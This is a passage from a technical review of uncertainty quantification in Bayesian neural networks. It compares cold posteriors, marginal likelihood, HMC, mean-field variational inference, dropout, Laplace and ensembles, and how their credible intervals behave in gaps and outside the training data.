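A tight prior narrows the interval and also moves the prediction. The best cubic is close to $x-0.16x^3$, whose linear coefficient is ten prior sds from zero. The prior therefore shifts the fit to $0.58x+0.25x^3$, whose coefficients are smaller overall. The resulting error is about as large as the noise inside the data, but exceeds 8 at $x=3$. Loosening the prior has less effect here, because a prior sd of 1 already gives an sd of 3.95 at $x=3$, almost the same as a flat prior. Loosening would matter more in a network with more weights than measurements, because the data leave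 many combinations of weights undetermined, and these keep their prior variance.

With a flat prior, the epistemic sd at every input is proportional to the noise sd, so if the noise sd is learned from the residuals, the fit inside the data determines the interval's width outside it. If the eleven measurements came from a noiseless simulation, fitting the cubic would give a noise sd of about 0.0005, and the interval at $x=3$ would be 200 times narrower but centred on the same wrong prediction. If a model is too stiff, its misfit is included in the noise estimate, which widens the interval everywhere.

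Although adding terms to the polynomial widened its interval outside the data, adding hidden units to a network does not necessarily do so, because with suitably scaled priors a wider network comes closer to its GP limit. But size can also affect how well an approximation to the posterior works. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) fitted two networks to one-dimensional sinusoidal data using mean-field variational inference (MFVI), which approximates the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. The network with layers of 512 units had much wider intervals than the one with layers of 16, even where there were data, although the mean predictions of both fitted reasonably well.

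### Cold posteriors

A temperature changes the posterior to

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A cold posterior has $T<1$, which is equivalent to counting every observation $1/T$ times and multiplying the variance of a normal prior by $T$. In a linear model with normal noise, this multiplies the epistemic variance by $T$ at every input and leaves the mean prediction unchanged. Some methods raise only the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and keep the prior as it is, which in general also changes the mean prediction.

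Wenzel, Roth and colleagues started the dispute over cold posteriors in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled the weights of an image classifier and found that its predictions improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1. At $T=1$, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. A classifier of film reviews did best with $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, $T=1$ should be best on average, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

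Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampler on small networks with data drawn from the prior. It agreed with HMC, and $T=1$ was best, as the theory requires. They then found that a typical network drawn from the prior assigned nearly every image to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, instead blamed the likelihood. They argued that the usual models assume far more label noise than carefully labelled image sets contain, and that cooling partly corrects this. They also showed that in GP regression the posterior at any positive temperature is the exact posterior under some modified prior, so tuning $T$ there is much like tuning the prior to the data.

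*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used HMC on larger networks and found no need for cooling. It attributed the benefit of cooling seen in other work largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In 2022, however, Seth Nabarro and colleagues found that the benefit could persist when the model treated augmentation in a principled way.

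The most recent comparison suggests that the cold posterior effect comes from the approximation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximate methods with four families of prior on three image sets, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The experiments used no augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the results. MFVI benefited strongly from cooling, while methods that train several networks and push them apart were much less sensitive to it. Switching between normal and heavier-tailed priors made little difference, but the experiments held the priors' scales fixed and so did not test the setting that affected the cubic.

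As of late 2026, nobody has found a single cause of the effect, and it probably has several. The more serious limitation for extrapolation is that these classifiers were scored mainly on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. A lower temperature can improve that score while making the intervals too narrow on other kinds of data. Cooling can help even where one would expect uncertainty to be useful. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures improved agents that learn by trial and error in simple video games, but notes that cooling deliberately understates uncertainty.

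### One temperature for two regions

Odgers and colleagues studied the same question in regression, with a correct prior and likelihood. In a linear model, MFVI finds the right mean but cannot represent correlations between weights. If two input variables always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their weights well and the difference badly. MFVI's independent normals give the sum too much variance and the difference too little. The interval is therefore too wide at points like the training data and too narrow at a point where the two variables move apart. Odgers and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the MFVI variance is never below the exact variance.

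They then looked for the temperature that brought MFVI closest to the exact posterior on standard regression data sets, using a model with 500 fixed basis functions, whose exact posterior is available. The best temperature was below 1 on training inputs and similar test inputs by all five measures of closeness they tried. It was always higher, and often above 1, on test inputs chosen to be unlike the training data. A user who tunes $T$ on ordinary held-out data would therefore choose a cold posterior, which shrinks intervals that were already too narrow.

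Even with an exact posterior, a single temperature cannot correct the intervals both inside and outside the data. The line's 95% interval would need a temperature of about 77 to reach the sine at $x=3$. That temperature would raise the standard deviation at $x=1$ from 0.056 to 0.50, although the line's actual error there is 0.045.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that raising the likelihood to a power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples. This result applies once the posterior has concentrated, and how much data that takes depends on where one predicts, so the choice of power can still matter outside the data. The cubic's epistemic sd is already smaller than the noise at $x=1$, but bringing it down to the noise level at $x=3$ would require repeating each of the eleven measurements about 1,600 times.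 *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives conditions under which the posterior mean behaves well in large samples even when the power depends on the data, but still describes practical advice on choosing the power as an open question.

### What the marginal likelihood rewards

Instead of holding back data, one can choose the settings that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

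$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each factor in the product on the right is a prediction of one measurement from those before it, so a model scores well if it would have predicted the data accurately and with confidence. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and has less left for the one that occurred. The score therefore discourages overfitting without a validation set, but it measures predictions only at training inputs.

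With a normal prior of sd 1 on each coefficient, the marginal likelihood of the line is about 50 times that of the cubic. Averaging over the three polynomials, with equal prior probabilities, would give the cubic a weight of 2%. The line is favoured, even though it misses by 17 sds at $x=3$, because the curve is barely detectable in eleven measurements with this much noise. Repeating each measurement a hundred times would reverse the ranking, but the cubic's sd at $x=3$ would then be 0.40 and its error 3.4 sds, so the better model's interval would be too narrow. D'Angelo and Henning's argument that better generalisation can mean less uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

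### A Bayesian last layer

*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) shows how the marginal likelihood can leave the width of credible intervals outside the training data almost undetermined. In the paper's network, only the output layer's weights have a distribution. The earlier layers are ordinary fitted layers that turn an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$. The output is a linear regression on those features, so the last layer's posterior is exact.

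They measure extrapolation by asking how hard it is to build the new input's features out of the training features. Give each training point a share $\nu_i$, which may be negative, let the shares add up to 1, and call whatever the mixture fails to reproduce the residual $e$. The affine cost is

$$c(x)=\min_{\nu,e}\ \sum_i\nu_i^2+\alpha\lVert e\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\nu_i\phi(x_i)+e=\phi(x),\ \ \sum_i\nu_i=1.$$

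Here $\alpha$ is the prior variance of the last-layer weights divided by the noise variance. Fiedler and Lucia prove that, with a flat prior on the output bias, $c(x)$ equals the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance. For the straight line, the only feature is $x$ itself, and no residual is needed. At $x=0$, the mixture can use eleven equal shares, giving $c(0)=1/11$. At $x=3$, it needs large positive shares on the right and negative ones on the left, giving $c(3)=2.14$ and again an sd of 0.146.

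In a network with many features, the training points may occupy only a small part of the feature space. A new input outside that part has a residual, which is the part of its features that no mixture of the training points' features can match, and $\alpha$ determines how much this residual widens the interval. The training points have no residual, and the marginal likelihood is computed only from them. It is therefore nearly flat as $\alpha$ increases beyond its best value, even though the interval outside the data keeps widening.

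Fiedler and Lucia's remedy is to train the network by marginal likelihood, then reset only $\alpha$ to maximise the log predictive density on validation data. They tested it on one simulated function with two outputs. The true noise standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.2, and the network estimated them as 0.051 and 0.17.

| Method | Log density, training | Log density, test |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, $\alpha$ from marginal likelihood | 0.42 | $-18.14$ |
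| Last layer, $\alpha$ reset | 0.41 | $-1.83$ |
| All weights Bayesian, MFVI | 0.00 | $-2.30$ |

Resetting $\alpha$ greatly improved the test score but changed the training score by only 0.01. Before the reset, the last-layer method did far worse than MFVI on the test data. The reset also raised the score from $-19.20$ to $-1.95$ for a last layer added to a network trained without the marginal likelihood, so most of the gain came from the reset.

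The validation data must include points that need a residual, or they will be no more help in choosing $\alpha$ than the training data are. In practice this requires some measurements from outside the training range, and the same value of $\alpha$ must then be used at every other distance and in every other direction. Fiedler and Lucia report log densities, not coverage, so the intervals may still be too wide or too narrow.

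### Wider intervals from low-rank weights

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) changes the network's flexibility by writing each large weight matrix as a product of two thin ones, $W=AB^\top$. An $m\times n$ matrix then needs $r(m+n)$ entries instead of $mn$, where $r$ is the chosen rank. The entries of $A$ and $B$ have independent normal distributions, but the weights are correlated because many of them depend on the same entries.

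A one-dimensional regression used 1,024 training points between $-0.1$ and 0.6. A rank of 16 in the middle layer cut the number of parameters from 20,802 to 7,202. The widths below are medians for the central 50% interval of the sampled functions, which is much narrower than a 95% interval.

| Network | Width inside | Width outside | Root mean square test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.495 |
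| Low rank | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.503 |

Toure and Stephens describe the wider outside interval as more conservative and an improvement. They report no coverage for this experiment, and the other numbers suggest that both networks were badly overconfident. If the sampled functions are roughly normal, a width of 0.094 corresponds to an sd of 0.07. The typical test error on inputs between $-0.25$ and 0.85 was about seven times that. The low-rank interval was also nearly twice as wide inside the data, so it was hardly better at distinguishing the two regions. A temperature of about 4 would have widened the full-rank intervals by a similar factor. The "outside" region also started at 0.5, within the training range, which makes the comparison even less clear.

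Two settings explain part of the narrowness, because they treat the data as more informative than they are. Toure and Stephens scaled the term that keeps the weights near the prior to a ten-thousandth of its usual size, which is close to counting each measurement 10,000 times. They also fixed the noise sd at 0.02, but the real noise sd reaches about 0.13 because their formula adds the noise inside two sine waves as well as to the output, which multiplies its effect by up to 6.7.

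Toure and Stephens trained networks to forecast air pollution in Beijing and measured coverage on held-out data from the same city. The 95% intervals contained 79.0% of held-out values for the low-rank network and 78.8% for the full-rank one. SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights collected late in training, reached 97.3%, but its intervals averaged 87 units wide, compared with a mean absolute error of 10.5. For Guangzhou, which has a different climate, they tested only whether uncertainty was higher than in Beijing. A randomly chosen Guangzhou case had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen Beijing case 71% of the time with the low-rank network and 49% with the full-rank one, no better than chance. The low-rank network's uncertainty distinguished the cities much better, although the two networks had almost the same coverage in Beijing.

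## Computing the posterior by sampling or by faster approximations

Once a user has chosen the network, the prior and the noise level, the posterior and the exact width of its credible interval at every input are fixed. In practice, the user gets either a finite set of draws from that posterior or a simpler distribution that approximates it. The simpler distribution can give nearly the right width at the training inputs but a very different width elsewhere.

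### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC draws weights by simulating motion. Picture the current weights $w$ as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is minus the log of the posterior density, so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. A random push sends the ball a long way without taking it far up the slopes. The push is a momentum $m$ with one entry for each weight, and the total energy is

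$$H(w,m) = -\log\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big] + \tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

Each draw takes three steps:

1. Draw every entry of $m$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Follow the motion for $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\Delta$. Each one changes the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half step:

$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla\log p(w\mid D),\qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m,\qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla\log p(w\mid D).$$

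3. Accept the new weights $w'$ with probability $\min\big(1, e^{H(w,m)-H(w',m')}\big)$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and count it again.

Exact motion would keep $H$ constant, and the sampler would then accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps only approximate this motion, and the third step corrects for their error. Suppose a single weight has a standard normal posterior, and let $w=1$, $m=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.5$. One leapfrog step moves the weight to 1.125 and raises the energy from 0.625 to 0.633, so the acceptance probability is 99%. Larger steps make larger errors. For one image classifier, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5% when the step size rose fiftyfold.

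The path should also be long enough for the new draw to differ from the old one. If every weight had a normal posterior with sd $\alpha$, the ball would swing back and forth. After a quarter of a full swing, a simulated time of $\pi\alpha/2$, its position would depend only on the push, so the new draw would be independent of the old. The same paper recommends this path length with $\alpha$ set to the prior sd, because most weights in its networks had a posterior sd close to their prior sd. A long path made of short steps takes tens of thousands of gradient evaluations for each draw.

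### Do the chains agree where it matters?

A chain of draws can miss part of the posterior without any sign that it has done so, so users start several chains from different random weights, discard the early draws from each, and compare the rest.

Comparing weights between chains can mislead. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the function the same. A layer of 50 units has about $3\times10^{64}$ such orderings, and two chains can be in different ones and still make identical predictions. Two chains can also give each weight the same spread but make different predictions, because predictions depend on how the weights are correlated.

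A common check is $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled draws with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 98% of those on film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights.

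The same paper ran two chains on a one-dimensional regression with 120 measurements in three groups, with inputs between $-10$ and $-6$, 6 and 10, and 14 and 18. The two chains gave almost identical predictive distributions, which were wide away from the data, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the predictive mean. This is good evidence that the sampler works but weak evidence about coverage in real problems, because the true function was drawn at random from the same network and prior as the fitted model, with the same noise. Exact intervals were therefore bound to be calibrated on average.

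HMC chains that agree on familiar inputs can agree less on unfamiliar ones. One chain chose the same class as the combined prediction of the other two on 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on 86% of images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed these draws and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, much more than it varied within a chain. Anyone computing an interval at $x=3$ should therefore compare the chains there as well as at the training inputs.

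### Mean-field variational inference

Call MFVI's approximate distribution $q$, and let $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ be the mean and sd of its independent normal for weight $w_i$. MFVI chooses these means and sds to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n\mid f(x_n;w))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. For a weight with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_p^2)$ it is

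$$\frac{s_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12 - \ln\frac{s_i}{\sigma_p}.$$

Each training step draws standard normal numbers $\varepsilon_i$, sets $w_i=\mu_i+s_i\varepsilon_i$, and adjusts every $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ along the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$. To make a prediction, the user draws $K$ sets of weights from $q$ and treats them as posterior draws when computing the mean and variance. With a known noise sd $\sigma$, the approximate 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the epistemic variance and $\sigma^2$. The other approximations use the same interval formula with a different epistemic variance.

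The ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so maximising it finds the $q$ of the permitted form that minimises this divergence. The divergence is very large if $q$ gives probability to weights that have almost no posterior probability. When the posterior is a narrow ridge running diagonally across two weights, the best $q$ is a small blob that fits inside the ridge and covers little of its length.

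Suppose the eleven measurements in the straight-line example run from $x=9$ to $x=11$ instead of from $-1$ to $1$. The exact interval shifts with them, but the slope and intercept become strongly correlated, because a steeper line must have a lower intercept to pass through the same points. MFVI leaves out this correlation and gives the line a variance of $\sigma^2(1/11 + x^2/1104.4)$.

| Input | Exact sd | MFVI sd |
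|---|---|---|
| 10 (centre of the data) | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| 11 (edge of the data) | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| 13 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.478 | 0.030 |

The credible interval from mean-field variational inference (MFVI) is narrowest at $x=0$, far outside the data, because the line's height there depends only on the intercept. Centring the inputs fixes this for a line by making the slope and intercept independent. In a network, shifting the inputs cannot remove the correlations among all the hidden units at once.

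### Dropout, Laplace and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout requires only a small change to ordinary training. Each training step switches off each hidden unit with probability $p$ and penalizes large weights. The random switching continues at prediction time, and the spread of the outputs from $K$ passes through the network serves as the epistemic sd. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted this procedure as a kind of variational inference in 2016, although its objective is not strictly an ELBO.

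If 50 active units contribute equally to the output and $p=0.1$, the standard deviation of dropout's predictions is 4.7% of their mean, regardless of how many measurements there are or how far the input is from them. Foong and colleagues cite an objection by Ian Osband and colleagues that duplicating the data set leaves dropout's predictive distribution unchanged. The exact interval around the straight line, by contrast, narrows with repeated measurements.

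The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, at the weights $\hat w$ where the posterior density peaks. It then fits a normal distribution whose covariance matches the curvature at the peak. In practice, users compute the covariance from first derivatives:

$$\Sigma = \Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^\top + \mathrm{diag}(1/\sigma_i^2)\Big]^{-1}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at $\hat w$, and $\sigma_i$ is the prior sd of weight $i$. Sampling weights from this normal distribution often gives terrible fits, because the true posterior curves away from it. Linearised Laplace instead treats the output as a linear function of the weights near $\hat w$. The epistemic variance is then $g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x)$, and the 95% interval is

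$$f(x;\hat w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2 + g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x)}.$$

For a straight line, $g(x)=(1,x)$, and with a flat prior the epistemic variance is exactly $s^2(x)$. In a tanh network, $g(x)$ stops changing once the hidden units saturate, so the width of the linearised interval levels off far from the data, as does that of the exact interval.

A deep ensemble consists of $K$ networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Users treat them as $K$ draws from the posterior, but nothing in the procedure makes their spread match the posterior's. An ensemble of cubics fitted by least squares to the sine measurements would have no spread at $x=3$, because every member would reach the same best fit, whereas the exact posterior sd there is 4.0. Estimates of the spread are also imprecise when the ensemble is small, with a relative error in the sd of about 35% for five members.

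Haußmann and colleagues describe repulsive ensembles, which address the problem of members ending up too similar by adding a penalty when two members give similar outputs. The theory that justifies treating the members as posterior draws requires a penalty strength of 1, but users may tune it, and the width of the credible intervals outside the training data then depends partly on that choice.

### Gap tests

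In 2019, Foong and colleagues compared several of these methods on two clusters of noisy sine measurements, using a network with one layer of 50 tanh units. HMC and linearised Laplace gave narrow intervals at the clusters and wider ones in the gap between them, but MFVI gave intervals of about the same width in both places. All the methods used the same kind of network and the true noise sd, so MFVI's approximation caused the difference. A variational method that allowed correlations between all the weights also gave wider intervals in the gap, although its intervals were slightly too wide at the clusters.

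Their tests on standard regression data sets gave the same ranking. With randomly chosen test points, MFVI and linearised Laplace had the best log predictive densities. When the test set was the middle third of the data along one input, MFVI and a single fitted network both failed badly on two data sets, one about the energy use of buildings and the other about ship propulsion. The single network scored dozens or hundreds of nats below linearised Laplace on these sets. A prediction that scores 100 nats below a correct one has typically missed by about 14 of its own standard deviations. On three other sets, the single network was competitive with the Bayesian methods, which suggests that leaving out the middle third does not always make a hard test.

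Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on random test points and avoided a catastrophic score in a gap in the training data. The evidence covers only small tanh networks. ReLU units caused problems with the linearisation, and the full method must invert a matrix with one row per weight. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) failed in the same way in Vashishtha's 2026 ring experiment.

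### Two theorems for one hidden layer

The follow-up paper by Foong and colleagues explains the failure for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

The first theorem is about mean-field distributions, in which all the weights and biases are independent normals. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a third input $r$ on the straight line between them. Suppose that the line passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are. Alternatively, suppose that the line crosses at right angles a plane on which one of the inputs is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are. In either case,

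$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$. A gap in the middle of the data often lies on a line that meets these conditions, because users normally centre their inputs on zero.

The second theorem covers dropout that never switches off the inputs themselves. The variance is then convex in the input, so between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The variance anywhere on the line between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those inputs, wherever the line runs.

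To prove these results, hold the first-layer weights fixed. The input $a_i(x)$ to hidden unit $i$ is then a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. Because the output weights $v_i$ are independent of each other and of the output bias $b$, their variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\text{first layer}] = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(v_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2.$$

The square of a ReLU is convex because it is zero on one side of its kink and a rising parabola on the other. Any sum of such terms with positive coefficients is therefore convex too. Under dropout the first-layer weights are fixed, so this completes the proof. Under mean-field distributions they vary, which adds $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[v_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))]$ to the variance. This term need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it still satisfies the bound on the lines specified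 in the theorem.

A three-unit example shows why correlations matter. Let

$$f(x) = z\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big]$$

with $z$ a standard normal number. This function is a triangular bump of random height between $-1$ and 1, and zero everywhere else. Its output weights are $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, so they are perfectly correlated. The last column below keeps the variance of each weight but makes the weights independent.

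| $x$ | sd, correlated weights | sd, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 |

If the three weights are correlated, they can vary together while their effects still cancel at $x=1$ and beyond. Without correlations, the prediction at $x=1$ can be fairly certain only if the weights have smaller variances. Shrinking all three variances by the same factor until the standard deviation (sd) at $x=1$ is 0.1 leaves an sd of only 0.035 in the middle of the gap, instead of 1.

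The theorems depend only on the form of the approximate distribution, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove the limitation. It would not matter if the exact posterior had the same limitation, as it does for a straight line. To test this, Foong and colleagues fitted a one-layer network with 50 ReLU units to two clusters of points in the plane. HMC and the exact GP for the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with a much larger standard deviation between the clusters than at them. With MFVI and dropout, the standard deviation was as small between the clusters as at them.

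Both theorems are about gaps in the data and imply little about extrapolation. A convex variance can grow without limit away from the data and still be the wrong size there. For example, the exact interval around the straight line has a convex variance but missed the sine by 17 sds. Assuming independence can make the outer interval too wide, as in the three-unit example at $x=2$, or too narrow, as in the shifted line at $x=13$, where MFVI gave a third of the exact sd.

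### Whether depth solves the problem

In principle, networks with two hidden layers do not have this restriction. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network, with either mean-field or dropout distributions, can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region.

For the mean-field case, suppose the second hidden layer has two units and the weights before it have almost no variance. The units' outputs are then nearly deterministic functions of the input. One is trained to follow the desired mean, up to a constant that the output bias supplies. The other is trained to follow the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has a standard normal distribution. The network's output therefore has the desired mean and variance at every input, including in a gap in the training data.

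The theorem does not guarantee that training will find these weights. Foong and colleagues tested whether it does on the two clusters by dividing the exact GP's sd by the approximate sd at 300 points along the line through both clusters. Between the clusters, the MFVI and dropout intervals were often about ten times too narrow, while at the clusters they were somewhat too wide. Adding layers did not help. HMC agreed closely with the GP for one and two hidden layers, but Foong and colleagues did not run it on deeper networks because they could not be sure it would converge.

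They also started the optimisation from weights that already gave a wide interval in the gap, and the uncertainty there disappeared as training continued. The ELBO is therefore at least part of the cause. One possible reason is its KL term. A weight whose sd is a hundredth of its prior sd adds at least 4.1 nats to that term, so a thousand nearly fixed weights add more than 4,000 nats. With a small data set, fixing that many weights may not improve the fit enough to offset this.

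Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that the mean-field assumption is not severely restrictive in deep networks. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, extended that argument and replied to the theorems. He proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance. He also used HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and found that, around one peak of the posterior, ignoring correlations between weights worsened the approximation much less in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

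Farquhar also objects that the bound weakens as the number of inputs grows. The bound on the variance inside a box is the sum of the variances at all its corners. With ten inputs, a box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners without breaking the bound. He adds that Foong and colleagues used small networks and small data sets, with at most 55 training points.

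His own gap test used 1,500 measurements of a fast sine wave in two clusters. MFVI showed little extra uncertainty in the gap with one hidden layer and considerably more with three, though still less than HMC. He tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find a good balance between the prior and the data, whereas Foong and colleagues did not use a temperature.

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Farquhar acknowledges that he has not shown that variational inference finds the good approximations that exist, and his larger experiments score image classifiers on test images similar to the training images. The experiments by Foong and colleagues are much closer to regression with a handful of inputs and a few dozen measurements. In that setting, MFVI's interval in a gap in the data needs checking against HMC or linearised Laplace, however deep the network is.

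### Choosing where to measure next

Misplaced uncertainty has practical consequences when a user relies on it to choose new measurements. Foong and colleagues tested this on the Naval ship-propulsion dataset, which has 11,934 cases with 14 inputs each. They trained each model on five random cases, then added the case with the largest predictive variance and retrained, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the root mean square test error, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

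| Method | Cases added | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | chosen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact GP | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI | chosen | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | chosen | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing cases by variance cut the exact GP's error to a third. With one-layer MFVI, the same rule gave six times the error of random choice, and the model did hardly better than predicting the average. Adding layers reduced the harm, but even with four, choosing by variance gave almost no benefit.

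The Naval data form clusters at different distances from the centre. The GP selected cases from every cluster. One-layer MFVI selected too many from the outer clusters and none from several others, including all those nearest the centre, as would be expected if its variance could grow outwards but not rise in the middle. Dropout failed because its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily. The experiment tests only whether the variance is larger in the right places, so it does not show that the GP's intervals had the right coverage.

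### When better sampling predicts worse

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared HMC with approximations, running HMC on all the training data at once for large networks. HMC did well on familiar data. In five small regression problems with random test points, it usually had lower errors and higher log predictive densities than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, it was the most accurate method for ordinary images but not for corrupted ones, which differ from the training data.

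| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single fitted network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% |

MFVI's predictive distribution matched HMC's less closely than those of the other approximate Bayesian methods and the ensemble, but MFVI was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. Accuracy on shifted data therefore does not show that a method approximates the posterior well.

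Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the data never constrain. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero), so the weights attached to them cannot affect the fit and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes a corner pixel nonzero at test time, every sampled network multiplies it by a weight drawn from the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the pixel does not affect the fitted network's output.

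This can also happen when the inputs vary, if they satisfy a linear relation $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$ throughout the training data, as two temperatures would if they always differed by ten degrees. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, with independent normal priors of equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases, one combination of the weights and bias in every hidden unit keeps exactly its prior distribution. This combination has no effect on the output while the relation holds, but when a new input breaks the relation, it adds random variation in proportion to the size of the break. With very few measurements, such relations can also arise by chance.

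In a linear model, the extra variation widens the interval but leaves the mean prediction the same as in ordinary training, whereas in a ReLU network it also shifts the mean. A unit whose total input is zero outputs zero, but adding a standard normal number to that input raises the average output to 0.40, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Across many units and layers, these shifts can make the prediction much less accurate. On the most severely pixelated photographs, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single fitted network.

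One remedy for the poor accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on corrupted images is a prior based on the spread of the training inputs. It gives first-layer weights a small variance along any direction in which the inputs hardly varied. This prior made HMC considerably more accurate on these images, and roughly competitive with ensembles, but did not solve the problem for every corruption.

This remedy may be wrong for an engineer who needs coverage. Suppose humidity was constant in every measurement, so its centred value was always zero, and its weight in a linear model has a prior sd of 1. At a new centred humidity of 2, the prior adds an sd of 2 to the prediction, which fairly reflects ignorance about an input nobody has varied. With the revised prior, the weight's sd might be 0.01, and the interval would hardly widen. An ensemble trained with a penalty on large weights has the same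 defect, because every member sets the weight to zero. The narrow interval is badly wrong unless humidity has no effect.

BNNs can be useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from predicting their outputs. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian image classifiers trained on at most 5,000 images were generally better at recognising such inputs than ordinary networks.

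The 2026 toy experiment by Haußmann and colleagues bears more directly on regression. Four methods in it departed from nominal coverage when tested beyond the training range. The BNN used MFVI, which ignores correlations between weights, so its coverage errors could come from that approximation or from the network and prior. Running HMC on the same network with the same prior would separate the two causes.

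## Adding a physical law to the network

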